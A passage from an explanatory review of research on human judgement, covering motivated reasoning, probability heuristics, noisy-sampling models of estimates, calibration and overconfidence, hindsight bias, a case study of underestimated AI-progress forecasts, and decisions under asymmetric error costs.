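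The experiment is the best evidence that motives can change how people weigh political news. It can't show how much ordinary political disagreement comes from motives, because real news contains information and people bring different beliefs to it.

### Good news and bad news

Researchers can also separate motive from belief by giving people feedback about their ability, because they can calculate exactly how far the feedback should move a person's estimate. Mobius and colleagues gave people an intelligence test and then told them several times whether they were in the top half of scorers. Each message had a 75% chance of being right, so "yes" and "no" were equally strong evidence, but people changed their estimates more after a "yes".

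Other experiments have had mixed results. Thaler lists two more in which people responded more to good news than to bad, by Eil and Rao and by Charness and Dave, and five that do not support this pattern. He suspects that the usual method misses small effects of motive because people infer far too little from all such signals, good or bad. In his own experiment, people placed more trust in messages saying that they had outperformed others, though in later work he found this only among men. Alternatively, the effect may occur only in some settings. Eil and Rao, for example, gave people feedback about their attractiveness and intelligence, and Hahn and Harris note that both leave plenty of room for interpretation.

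The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues reported a more general asymmetry in 2011. They asked 19 people to estimate their chances of experiencing 80 unpleasant events, such as serious illness. After each estimate, the participants saw how often the event happens to people like them, and later they estimated their own chances again. They changed their estimates more when the average risk was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher. Sharot and colleagues concluded that people stay optimistic by learning less from bad news than from good news.

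Hahn and Harris object that this method can make unbiased people look optimistic. Consider a woman with no family history of a disease who thinks the average risk is 30% and her own is 20%. She then learns that the average is 25%. This is good news, and if she applies Bayes' rule she should lower her own risk to about 16%. But 25% is higher than her own estimate of 20%, so the experimenters would classify it as bad news and count her as having failed to raise her estimate when she should have. Hahn and Harris report simulations in which rational agents appeared to update optimistically because of such errors.

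Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the asymmetry had held up in three further robustness tests. But in 2022 Burton and colleagues found the same asymmetry with events that were neither good nor bad. People have no reason to be optimistic about neutral events, so the method can apparently produce the asymmetry without any motive. People may still treat good and bad news differently, but experiments on life events are weak evidence that they do. Feedback experiments with a proper Bayesian standard are more informative, but their results conflict.

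### Do numerate people reason more politically?

If people need a justification for what they want to believe, those who are better at finding justifications might be more biased. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has made the best-known case for this. He argues in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that motives can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions.

Kahan and colleagues tested the idea on 1,111 American adults, in a study first released in 2013. Some saw the results of a trial of a skin cream:

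| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who did not. This is easy to miss because 223 is the largest number, which makes the cream seem to work. Numerate people were more likely to notice the lower rate. Other participants saw the same numbers as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime going up or down in different cities. Among people with low numeracy, those whose politics agreed with the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points.

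Kahan proposes that numerate people use their skill when they dislike the answer that first seems right, and otherwise accept it. They might also do this without a political motive. Someone with good reason to believe that gun bans reduce crime may recheck figures that seem to show the opposite, just as an accountant rechecks a total that looks wrong.

*Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) examined this possibility in three studies that measured what people already believed about the facts. Political identity still affected their reasoning after allowing for these beliefs, which is some support for motivated reasoning in general. But this effect was no larger among more sophisticated thinkers, while the influence of prior factual beliefs did tend to grow with sophistication.

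Attempts to replicate Kahan's finding have also had mixed results. An early attempt by other researchers failed, but Kahan and Ellen Peters reported a successful replication in 2017. Persson and colleagues did not find the effect in a preregistered replication in 2021, and in 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) found that people with higher cognitive ability were better at judging news, even when the correct judgement contradicted their own position, although on some topics ability made motivated decisions more common. The claim that numerate people are generally more polarised by evidence now looks doubtful, but it may hold for particular topics.

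### Can beliefs explain the biases without motives?

Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, propose that many biases need no motive. They trace 17 of them to six basic beliefs, combined with a tendency to process information in ways that fit existing beliefs. One of the six is "I make correct assessments of the world". Someone who believes this will tend to think that other people are biased but she is not (the bias blind spot), and that a balanced news report is slanted against her side (the hostile media bias). Psychologists have studied these two errors separately. Another basic belief, "I am good", could lead people to overrate their own performance and to blame their failures on circumstances.

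The experiments with patches of dots showed that people can search one-sidedly when little is at stake. Snyder and Swann found the same in 1978. They asked some participants to find out whether a stranger was an extravert and others whether the stranger was an introvert, and both groups mostly looked for signs of the trait they had been asked about.

Such results don't show that motives have no effect, and Oeberst and Imhoff accept that other factors may strengthen or weaken the biases. Their proposal is also hard to test against a motivational one, because they count any hypothesis that a person considers true or might check as a belief, however weak or unfounded, and nearly every motive comes with such a belief. A Democrat who trusts a message that favours Democrats may want it to be true, or may believe that her party is usually right. People may also believe "I am good" partly because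 they would like it to be true. The most useful experiments would vary what people want without changing their beliefs, as Kunda tried to do by comparing women with men.

In 2023, Dan Simon and Stephen Read proposed a rival theory, coherence-based reasoning, which holds that people try to make everything they have in mind fit together. A detective who suspects the butler and then hears a witness give him an alibi could make the evidence fit her belief by deciding that the witness is lying. She could also change her belief to fit the evidence by dropping her suspicion, or do a little of both.

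Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025), in *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, argue that the two theories are compatible, and that their own describes the special case in which people change how they evaluate the evidence but keep their belief. They expect this to happen when a belief is strong, or when a task has just given someone a belief that no earlier belief or clear evidence contradicts. Engel and Glöckner, for example, asked people to act as prosecutor or defence counsel in the same case. Participants played down the evidence against their assigned side, and their role affected the verdict they thought likely.

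Researchers have hardly tested these predictions, because most studies measure either how people treat the evidence or how their beliefs change, but not both. One result seems to contradict the predictions. Hall and colleagues secretly reversed answers that people had just given to a political questionnaire, then asked them to explain what they had supposedly written. Many defended the reversed opinions. Oeberst and colleagues suggest that these people may just have been trying not to look inattentive.

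## How people arrive at probabilities and how sure they feel

After gathering and weighing the evidence, a detective still has to judge how likely it is that a suspect committed the murder, and how confident to be in that estimate. She can't look the probability up, and she probably won't calculate it. According to one theory, she answers an easier question instead, such as how much the suspect resembles a murderer. According to a rival theory, she counts similar cases in memory, much as probability theory requires, but makes random mistakes in counting.

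### Judging by resemblance

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described three heuristics that people use in place of calculation. One is representativeness, judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. When people read that a man is meek, solemn, meticulous and introverted, they rank his possible occupations in the same order by likelihood as by his resemblance to a typical worker in each. They therefore rate librarian as more likely than farmer, although farmers are far more common.

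The theory implies that anything that doesn't affect resemblance won't affect the judgement. Tversky and Kahneman asked students which of two hospitals had more days in a year when over 60% of the babies born were boys. One hospital had about 45 births a day and the other about 15. Of the 95 students, 53 answered that the numbers would be about the same, and only 21 chose the small hospital. The small hospital is the right answer. It would have about 55 such days and the large one about 25, because small samples stray further from an even split.

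In their most famous problem, from 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second answer. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second answer can't be more probable. This error is the best-known case of the conjunction fallacy. The representativeness account is that people make it because Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

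Later experiments have found the same error, but less often. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the problem to 361 students, some of whom could discuss it with one or two others before answering. These are the percentages who got it wrong:

| | No payment for accuracy | $4 for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
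| In threes | 26% | 10% |

Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy is not a serious concern for economics. That seems too strong, since a third of the people who answered alone for money still got it wrong. The experimenters also told the paid students that there was a correct answer, which may have alerted them to a logical puzzle, so payment may not be the only reason they did better.

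Some of the errors could be misunderstandings. People may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist when it appears next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, review experiments that guard against this by adding "bank teller and not a feminist" as an option, or by having people bet on the outcomes. The error rate in these experiments falls, but only to between 10% and 50%.

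In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) avoided the contrast by asking each of 1,032 people about only one description. Those asked about "bank tellers" estimated, on average, that 9.9 out of 100 people like Linda fit the description, while those asked about "bank tellers and feminists" estimated 18.8. Changing the wording to "bank tellers and are feminists" made no real difference (19.6).

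The same people also read about James, a rebellious dropout from a Bohemian family who travelled to Asia to learn crafts. They estimated that 18.4 out of 100 people like him were Republicans and 15.2 were Republicans and artists. If they had judged only by resemblance, the second figure should have been higher, since James sounds more like a Republican artist than a Republican. The Linda result is solid, but it doesn't extend to every story with the same structure.

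People also commit the conjunction fallacy when there is nothing for a description to resemble. Costello and Watts cite experiments in which people judged imaginary aliens, bet on future events, or estimated the chance that Bob is a bank teller and Linda is a feminist. Fisk and Slattery tested adults with a poker chip game. A lone player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag where two of the ten chips are blue, a 20% chance. A team of two wins only if one player draws blue from a bag like that and the other draws blue from a bag where eight of the ten are blue, a 16% chance. Yet 29% of the adults thought the team was more likely to win. When the lone player's bag held eight blue chips, only 9% did.

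Fisk and Slattery suggested that high probabilities seem representative and low ones don't, but this stretches the idea of resemblance a long way. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults’ and children’s decision-making*, tested whether the chip errors and the errors about people have a common cause. Adults who made more of one kind tended to make more of the other, but asking participants to think aloud reduced only the errors about people, so the two kinds probably share some causes but not all.

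### Ease of recall and starting points

Availability, the second heuristic, means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which may be why people think homicide kills more people than diabetes. If people judge this way, they will go wrong when something other than frequency, such as news coverage, makes some examples easier to recall. McKenzie cites a study by Combs and Slovic, who found three times as many newspaper articles about homicide as about deaths from disease, although disease killed a hundred times as many people. This finding doesn't show whether people's errors come from their memories or from the filtered sample that newspapers gave them.

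Another experiment separates the effect of easy recall from the effect of filtered evidence. Tversky and Kahneman read people a list with more names of one sex than the other, but the names in the smaller group were more famous. Most people thought the smaller group was larger. They had heard every name, so nobody had filtered the evidence, and a separate check confirmed that the famous names were easier to recall.

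Ease of recall can cause a conjunction fallacy. People estimate that four pages of a novel contain more seven-letter words ending in "ing" than seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

Researchers have confirmed that people misjudge how common different causes of death are, but not that availability is the reason. In 2005 Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser tested several explanations of how people decide which of two risks kills more. The idea that people count cases they can recall explained their choices well. So did the idea that people's estimates are roughly right but too high for rare causes and too low for common ones, which assumes no special effect of vividness.

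The third heuristic is anchoring, in which people start from some number and adjust it too little. McKenzie describes an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number it showed, then asked for their best guess. The median guess was 25 when the wheel showed 10, and 45 when it showed 65.

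People can also supply their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate the product 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, or the same product with the numbers in descending order. The median guess was 512 for the ascending order and 2,250 for the descending order. Most people presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards, but both groups fell far short of the correct answer, 40,320.

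Anchoring is among the most reliable findings in this field. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated 13 psychological findings with 36 groups of participants, found large anchoring effects on questions such as the height of Mount Everest. The anchors were true statements, for example that the mountain is higher than a given figure. People might reasonably take such a statement as a hint, so the results confirm that anchors affect guesses but not that meaningless anchors do.

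### Counting from a faulty memory

Costello and Watts propose that people don't replace probability theory with anything. To estimate how often it snows, a person recalls past days and works out what proportion had snow. But each time she reads a memory she has some small chance, d, of misreading it, so that a snowy day counts as dry or a dry day as snowy. If the true proportion is P, she correctly counts a share 1 − d of the snowy days and wrongly adds a share d of the dry ones:

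mean estimate = P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d = (1 − 2d)P + d

Suppose that d is 0.1 and that 2 of the 100 days she recalls were snowy. On average, she counts 1.8 of those two days and 9.8 of the 98 dry days as snowy, so her estimate is 11.6%. If 90 of the days were snowy, she counts on average 81 of them and one of the ten dry days, so her estimate is 82%. If 50 were snowy, her average estimate is the correct 50%.

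Suppose someone estimates how often it snows by counting snowy days, and she misreads days at random, with the same chance of error for snowy and dry days. If snow is rare, she has many more dry days to mistake for snowy ones than the reverse, so her estimate will be too high on average. This could explain why people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, whether or not the rare ones are vivid.

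It could also explain why people's probability estimates for the parts of an event tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole. If an event divides into n parts that can't happen together, the estimates for the parts should add up to (n − 1)d more than the estimate for the whole, on average. With d at 0.1, splitting "death from natural causes" into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes would add 20 percentage points. When there are only two possibilities, such as rain and no rain, the two distortions cancel and the estimates should add up to 100% on average. Experiments have found both patterns. Tversky and Koehler had explained the first by suggesting that naming the parts draws attention to them, but they needed an extra assumption to explain the second.

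The cancelling suggests a sharper test. For any two events, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

According to Costello and Watts, a person's average estimate of each term is (1 − 2d) times the true value, plus d. Two terms are added and two subtracted, so the four d's cancel, leaving (1 − 2d) times the true total, which is zero. Suppose 60% of days are cloudy, 30% are cold, 20% are both and 70% are at least one. With d at 0.1, the average estimates are 58%, 34%, 26% and 66%. All four are wrong, but 58 + 34 − 26 − 66 is still zero.

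Costello and Watts first tested this on 83 people who had estimated the chances of Irish weather, such as "cloudy", "cold", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". The sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, very close to zero. Yet the same people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases, and in 51% they rated "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts.

The second test was less successful. The sum averaged −3.90 for 66 people who each judged nine pairs of events. If all 594 values were independent, which isn't quite true, that average would be more than three standard errors from zero. Another sum that should have been zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts pooled the two and got almost exactly zero, but this was because the errors cancelled out, not because the prediction was accurate. Both averages were small compared with how widely individual answers varied, but they were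 not exactly zero.

They argue that heuristics could produce such cancelling only by an unlikely coincidence, but at least one simple rule produces it automatically. Under this rule, people estimate "A and B" by averaging the two probabilities with twice as much weight on the lower one, and "A or B" with twice as much weight on the higher. If A has a probability of 30% and B 60%, they estimate 40% for "A and B" and 50% for "A or B", and 30 + 60 − 40 − 50 is zero. Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues have proposed a rule of this kind, though not necessarily with weights that mirror each other exactly.

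If people averaged the probabilities of two events, they would commit the conjunction fallacy with nearly every pair, because an average always lies above the lower of two unequal numbers. People don't commit it that often. Nilsson and Juslin's model explains the exceptions by adding noise, so it predicts that noisier people will commit the fallacy less often. Costello and Watts found the opposite. They estimated each person's noise level, d, from sums of probability estimates in which one or two of the d's don't cancel, and people with a higher d committed more conjunction fallacies (a correlation of 0.57). But most of those sums include the estimate for "A and B" with a plus sign, so anyone who overestimates conjunctions, for whatever reason, will seem noisy, which partly builds in the correlation.

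### A useful correction for small samples

The same distortion can arise without any misreading. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suppose that people recall or imagine a small number of cases, N, and know better than to take the result at face value. Someone at a fair who can remember a single throw at a coconut, which hit, should not conclude that she always hits. She should start from a prior, a rough idea of what probabilities are usually like. In the simplest version, this has the same effect as adding β imaginary hits and β imaginary misses to the cases she recalls:

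mean estimate = (NP + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

With β = 1 and one successful throw, she estimates her chance of hitting at two thirds. With β = 1 and eight cases, the average estimate is 11.6% for a true probability of 2% and 82% for a true probability of 90%. The misreading model gives the same averages with d = 0.1, because the two formulas are the same whenever d = β ÷ (N + 2β).

The pull towards the middle, which looks like a defect of memory in one model, is therefore sound statistics in the other. It adds bias but can reduce the total error, as in the earlier example of estimating a disease rate from a sample of five. It also makes people's answers less than perfectly consistent with each other, but a person who draws a new sample for each question couldn't have made them consistent anyway.

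Zhu and colleagues looked for a realistic value of β in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. An earlier study had recorded how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" appear there and asked people what probabilities the phrases mean. From these data, Zhu and colleagues estimated β at 0.27. A correction that small would produce as much distortion as d = 0.1 only if people based their answers on about two cases.

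The models predict different answers for conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a frosty day is also icy. Suppose that 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 8% are both, so the right answer is 80%. In the misreading model with d at 0.1, half of the days a person counts as frosty were not frosty, and few of those were icy, so her average answer would be 43%. In the Bayesian sampler, she thinks only of frosty days, and the usual pull towards the middle makes her average answer 74%. Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments with events chosen to distinguish the models, and the sampler matched people's average answers better. Which model better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on how many cases the researchers assumed people had in mind.

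*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* provides more evidence for the sampler. Participants overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones, and those whose estimates were more consistent with one another were also more accurate. Earlier studies, such as the survey of economists about prostate cancer, had generally found no link between consistency and accuracy. The sampler is compatible with both results, so neither is a severe test of it.

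### The Linda problem without stereotypes

In the simple misreading model, people commit the conjunction fallacy by chance. Few people like Linda are bank tellers, and most of those few are probably feminists, so "bank teller" is only slightly more probable than "feminist bank teller". When someone estimates the two probabilities separately, with random errors, the second will often come out higher. The poker chip results fit this well, because a small error can reverse the order of 20% and 16%, but only a large one can reverse 80% and 16%.

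But random error will put two equal probabilities in the wrong order at most half the time, so the simple model can't produce an error rate above 50%. Costello and Watts argue that the rates of 80% and more came from confusing questions and that careful experiments stay within the limit. The 58% that Charness and colleagues found among unpaid students is only slightly above that limit. A result from Chandrashekar and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the model. People who judged "bank tellers and feminists" gave a higher average than other people gave for "bank tellers", and random errors that affect both questions equally can't reverse the averages.

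Both models can be extended to allow this. Checking whether someone is both a bank teller and a feminist takes more work, so people may misread more cases or, in the sampler, think of fewer. Suppose they believe that 5% of people like Linda are bank tellers and 4% are feminist bank tellers. With β = 1, 18 cases for the first question and five for the second, the average estimates are

(18 × 0.05 + 1) ÷ 20 = 9.5%

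(5 × 0.04 + 1) ÷ 7 = 17.1%

These are close to the answers people actually gave, 9.9% and 18.8%. But the fit isn't impressive, because the numbers could be chosen freely. With the same settings, the answers about James would require people to believe that about 15% of people like him are Republicans but only about 1% are Republican artists. Averaging doesn't explain the answers about James either, since 15.2 is not between the estimates for Republicans (18.4) and for artists (36.2).

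Models based only on how many cases people recall also leave out how strongly the description supports the added detail, which seems important. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of how number sense relates to probability judgements, attributes the fallacy partly to this support. Linda's biography, for example, is good evidence that she is a feminist. Resemblance may still be needed to explain which cases come to mind, even if people then judge likelihood by counting them.

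### Why the noise may serve a purpose

If people's answers depend on which few cases they think of, the same person should answer the same question differently at different times. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, review evidence that this happens even when nothing is hard to see or remember. When people choose twice between gambles of similar value, they reverse their choice about 25% of the time. When one gamble is clearly better in every respect, they reverse it only 2% to 5% of the time, so most of the reversals between similar gambles can't be slips of the finger. In one experiment on combining several clues, randomness in the reasoning itself caused two thirds of the variation.

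The variation also has a pattern. In one study, a participant tried to press a key a thousand times, once every three seconds. The intervals between presses drifted slowly, with occasional large jumps, whereas independent errors would have scattered evenly around an average. Sanborn and colleagues compare this pattern to methods statisticians use to explore a complicated set of possibilities. In these methods, a computer program starts from one hypothesis and makes a small random change to it. The program usually keeps the new hypothesis if it is more probable, but sometimes keeps a less probable one.

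Such randomness can help a search get past the first good answer it finds. Someone looking for the highest point of a landscape in the dark will stop at the top of the nearest hill if they only ever walk uphill, but may find a higher one if they sometimes walk downhill. Similarly, a detective who never considers a less likely suspect can't discover that the case against that suspect is stronger than it first seemed.

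Randomness can remain useful after a person has found the best hypothesis. Sanborn and colleagues imagine a driver who sees a gap in a crowd of geese crossing the road. The most likely outcome may be that the car gets through, but a driver who also imagines the less likely outcomes will stop. The driver can also judge how confident to be by how often the imagined outcomes turn out well.

This is a good argument that a mind that can't calculate exactly should use some randomness, but it doesn't show that people have the right amount. Sanborn and colleagues accept that noise is harmful when a driver has to press the correct pedal. They also haven't yet extended their framework to choices between gambles, even though some of their best evidence comes from such choices.

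A pull towards the middle isn't distinctive evidence of sampling either. In *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021) show that it can arise in a mind that follows Bayes' rule but needs more effort to hold more precise beliefs. Such a mind gradually forgets old evidence, overestimates small probabilities and never quite settles on an answer. They offer this as a possibility, without claiming that it fits people's behaviour better than other models.

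### Measuring whether confidence is justified

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days when she gives 20%, and so on. To find out whether her confidence is justified, one has to compare many of her forecasts with what happened, because a single dry day doesn't make a 70% forecast wrong.

Calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten, and three people forecast the weather each morning:

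| | Forecasts | Days with rain | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% every day | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 90% on five days | 4 of 5 | 0.17 |
| | 10% on the other five | 1 of 5 | |
| Carla | 80% on Ben's first five days | 4 of 5 | 0.16 |
| | 20% on the other five | 1 of 5 | |

The Brier score is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. This is the same squared penalty as in de Finetti's argument for coherence. Ben's penalty, for example, is 0.1² = 0.01 on each of the eight days when his forecast favors the actual outcome and 0.9² = 0.81 on each of the other two, a total of 1.70 over ten days.

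Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts never help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Ben is overconfident, since it rained on only 80% of the days when he gave a 90% chance. He still does better than Anna because he can tell wet days from dry ones. Carla can tell them apart as well as Ben can and is also calibrated. But ten days are far too few to judge the forecasters fairly. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain on each of five days will see at least one of them stay dry 41% of the time.

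How overconfident people appear also depends on which questions they are asked. If they judge which of two cities is larger, an experimenter can make them look overconfident by choosing pairs in which the more famous city is smaller. According to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, overconfidence shrinks when the questions are representative of those people normally meet, but the conjunction fallacy does not.

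Random error can also make people look overconfident. Some of the times someone says she is 95% sure, she is really less sure and noise has raised her answer. She will therefore be right less than 95% of the time when she gives that answer. In 1994 Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed that the same noisy answers can make people look overconfident when the experimenter groups the cases by stated probability, and too cautious when the experimenter groups them by true probability.

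### Three meanings of overconfidence

In 2008 the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy pointed out that researchers had used the word "overconfidence" for three different things. A student may think she got eight quiz questions right when she got six, which is overestimation. She may think she did better than most of the class when she did worse, which is overplacement. Or she may be too sure that her estimate is accurate, as when she is 90% certain that she got between seven and nine right. Moore and Healy called this overprecision.

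Overestimation and overplacement often go in opposite directions. On hard quizzes, people tend to overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others. On easy quizzes, they tend to underestimate their scores but think they did better than others.

Moore and Healy explain this by people's imperfect knowledge of their own results and even poorer knowledge of other people's. Suppose a student expects everyone to get about five questions out of ten right, but the quiz is so hard that everyone gets two. She has a rough sense that it went badly, so she guesses that she got three. She knows less about how the others did, so she stays closer to her original expectation and guesses that they got four. She has overestimated her own score but ranked herself too low. If the quiz is easy and everyone gets eight, she guesses seven for herself and six for the others for the same reason.

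A wish to feel superior can't explain why people rank themselves too low on hard tasks. It may still add to the effect of missing information, and people's willingness to believe "I am good" could matter more where no quiz score can prove them wrong.

Overprecision is the most persistent of the three forms of overconfidence. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the range typically contains it less than half the time.

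Small samples from memory could produce this error. Suppose someone thinks of four plausible values, drawn at random from the full range of possibilities, and reports the lowest and highest as her range. The true value is equally likely to fall into any of the five gaps that the four values create: below the lowest, above the highest, or into one of the three between. Two of the five gaps are outside the range, so it will miss 40% of the time. With n values the chance of a miss is

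2 ÷ (n + 1)

She would need 19 values to be right 90% of the time, assuming the values are independent. If each thought tends to resemble the last, as Sanborn and colleagues suggest, her range will be narrower still.

In 2007 Juslin, Winman and Hansson proposed that people treat the spread of a small sample as the spread of the world. This explains why people are much better calibrated when the experimenter supplies a range and asks how likely it is to contain the answer than when they supply the range themselves. On average, the share of a small sample that falls inside a fixed range matches the share in the population, but the sample's spread is too narrow. A person can therefore be too cautious about probabilities and too confident about ranges at the same time. In the Bayesian sampler, the imaginary cases moderate an extreme probability, but people may not correct the width of a range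 in a similar way.

Sampling is unlikely to be the only cause. Tversky and Kahneman described an illusion of validity, in which people feel confident because the evidence matches their prediction well, even when the evidence is poor. In one study, people read accounts of single lessons by student teachers. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings, even though one lesson can't reveal that much about how someone will teach in five years.

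Redundant evidence strengthens the illusion, because two test scores that always agree look more convincing than two that sometimes differ. Tversky and Kahneman also observed that psychologists who interview job candidates often stay confident in their impressions even when they know the research showing how badly such interviews predict success.

### Remembering that one knew it all along

People could correct their confidence by noticing how often they are wrong. Hindsight bias makes this harder, because after an event people tend to think that they predicted it or would have predicted it.

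In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some of them that one outcome had happened and asked them to answer as if they didn't know. They gave that outcome a higher probability than people who had read only the description, even when what he had told them was false. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked students to predict what would happen on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later to recall their predictions. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

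Suppose a manager gives a new product a 30% chance of success, and it succeeds. Her Brier penalty is 0.7² = 0.49, worse than if she had said 50%. If she later misremembers her forecast as 60%, the penalty seems to be only 0.16, so she doesn't ask what she missed. Over many forecasts, she may come to believe she is well calibrated and be too sure of the next one. She may also blame a colleague for failing to foresee something that nobody could have foreseen.

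All three sources of bias may contribute. Someone who can't recall an old estimate has to reconstruct it, and she has trouble ignoring what she has learned since. She may also prefer to remember herself as wise. Replacing old beliefs with better ones is usually a good habit, since knowing what happened is more useful than remembering what one expected. Participants had little pride at stake in a war they had never heard of, so the difficulty of ignoring what one knows probably matters more in that case than motive.

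### A recent case: forecasts of AI progress

Written forecasts allow a fairer check. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what had happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, included his own predictions, some of which he had made in August 2025 for a forecasting panel called LEAP:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
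|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
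| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

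The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, so his Brier penalty would be 0.86 if the solution is confirmed. The penalty for a 50% forecast would be only 0.25.

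So many errors in one direction are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because they are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. Suppose the slow trend would lead to a score of 30 and the fast one to 90, and both are equally likely. A forecast of 60 then matches the average outcome but is certain to be wrong by 30 points. If the fast trend continues, every forecast made this way will be too low. The chance that five forecasts are all too low is 1 in 32 if they are unrelated, but could be 1 in 2 if they depend on the same trend.

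The ranking of the forecasters has the same weakness. People who always expect rapid progress will do best whenever progress is rapid, whether or not they have good reasons. Company heads also benefit from optimism, and one fast period can't show whether they were well informed or had a bias that happened to match events.

The width of people's ranges is more revealing. A forecaster who isn't sure which of two trends will continue should give a range that covers both. Todd scored five LEAP forecasts. Three outcomes fell within his range and two were far above it. The misses suggest overprecision, but two misses with a common cause are only weak evidence of a habit.

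Todd also identifies a reasoning mistake that would have been a mistake whichever trend had continued. He hadn't fully grasped that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. This mistake makes people underestimate anything that grows exponentially, so others could test for it with questions unrelated to AI. He reports that his forecasts improved after he corrected both errors by the end of 2025, but by then he also had another year of evidence about the trend.

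Showing that superforecasters are generally too cautious would require their forecasts on many unrelated questions. Their record on other subjects is good. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. People also did not underestimate everything about AI. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and his forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

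## How the costs of error and the environment shape judgement

Under the Brier score, forecasting a 70% chance of rain when the true chance is 60% scores as badly, on average, as forecasting 50%. Outside such scoring rules, errors in opposite directions are rarely equally harmful. A smoke alarm that fails in a fire can kill, which is far worse than the nuisance of one set off by burnt toast. Some apparent biases may be adaptations to such unequal harms. Others may suit the environments in which people learn to judge, including those where other people argue back.

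### When one error costs more than the other

Let p be the probability that a danger is real, and let C(false alarm) and C(miss) be how much each error costs compared with the right choice. A person who acts has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If she does nothing, her expected cost is p × C(miss). Acting is the better choice when the second figure is larger, which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

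A walker who sees what might be a snake can make two errors. She can leap away from a stick, which is a false alarm, or fail to leap away from a snake, which is a miss. If the two errors are equally bad, she should leap when a snake is more likely than not. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, she should leap when the probability of a snake is above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. She may then leap away from 99 sticks for every snake and still be choosing well.

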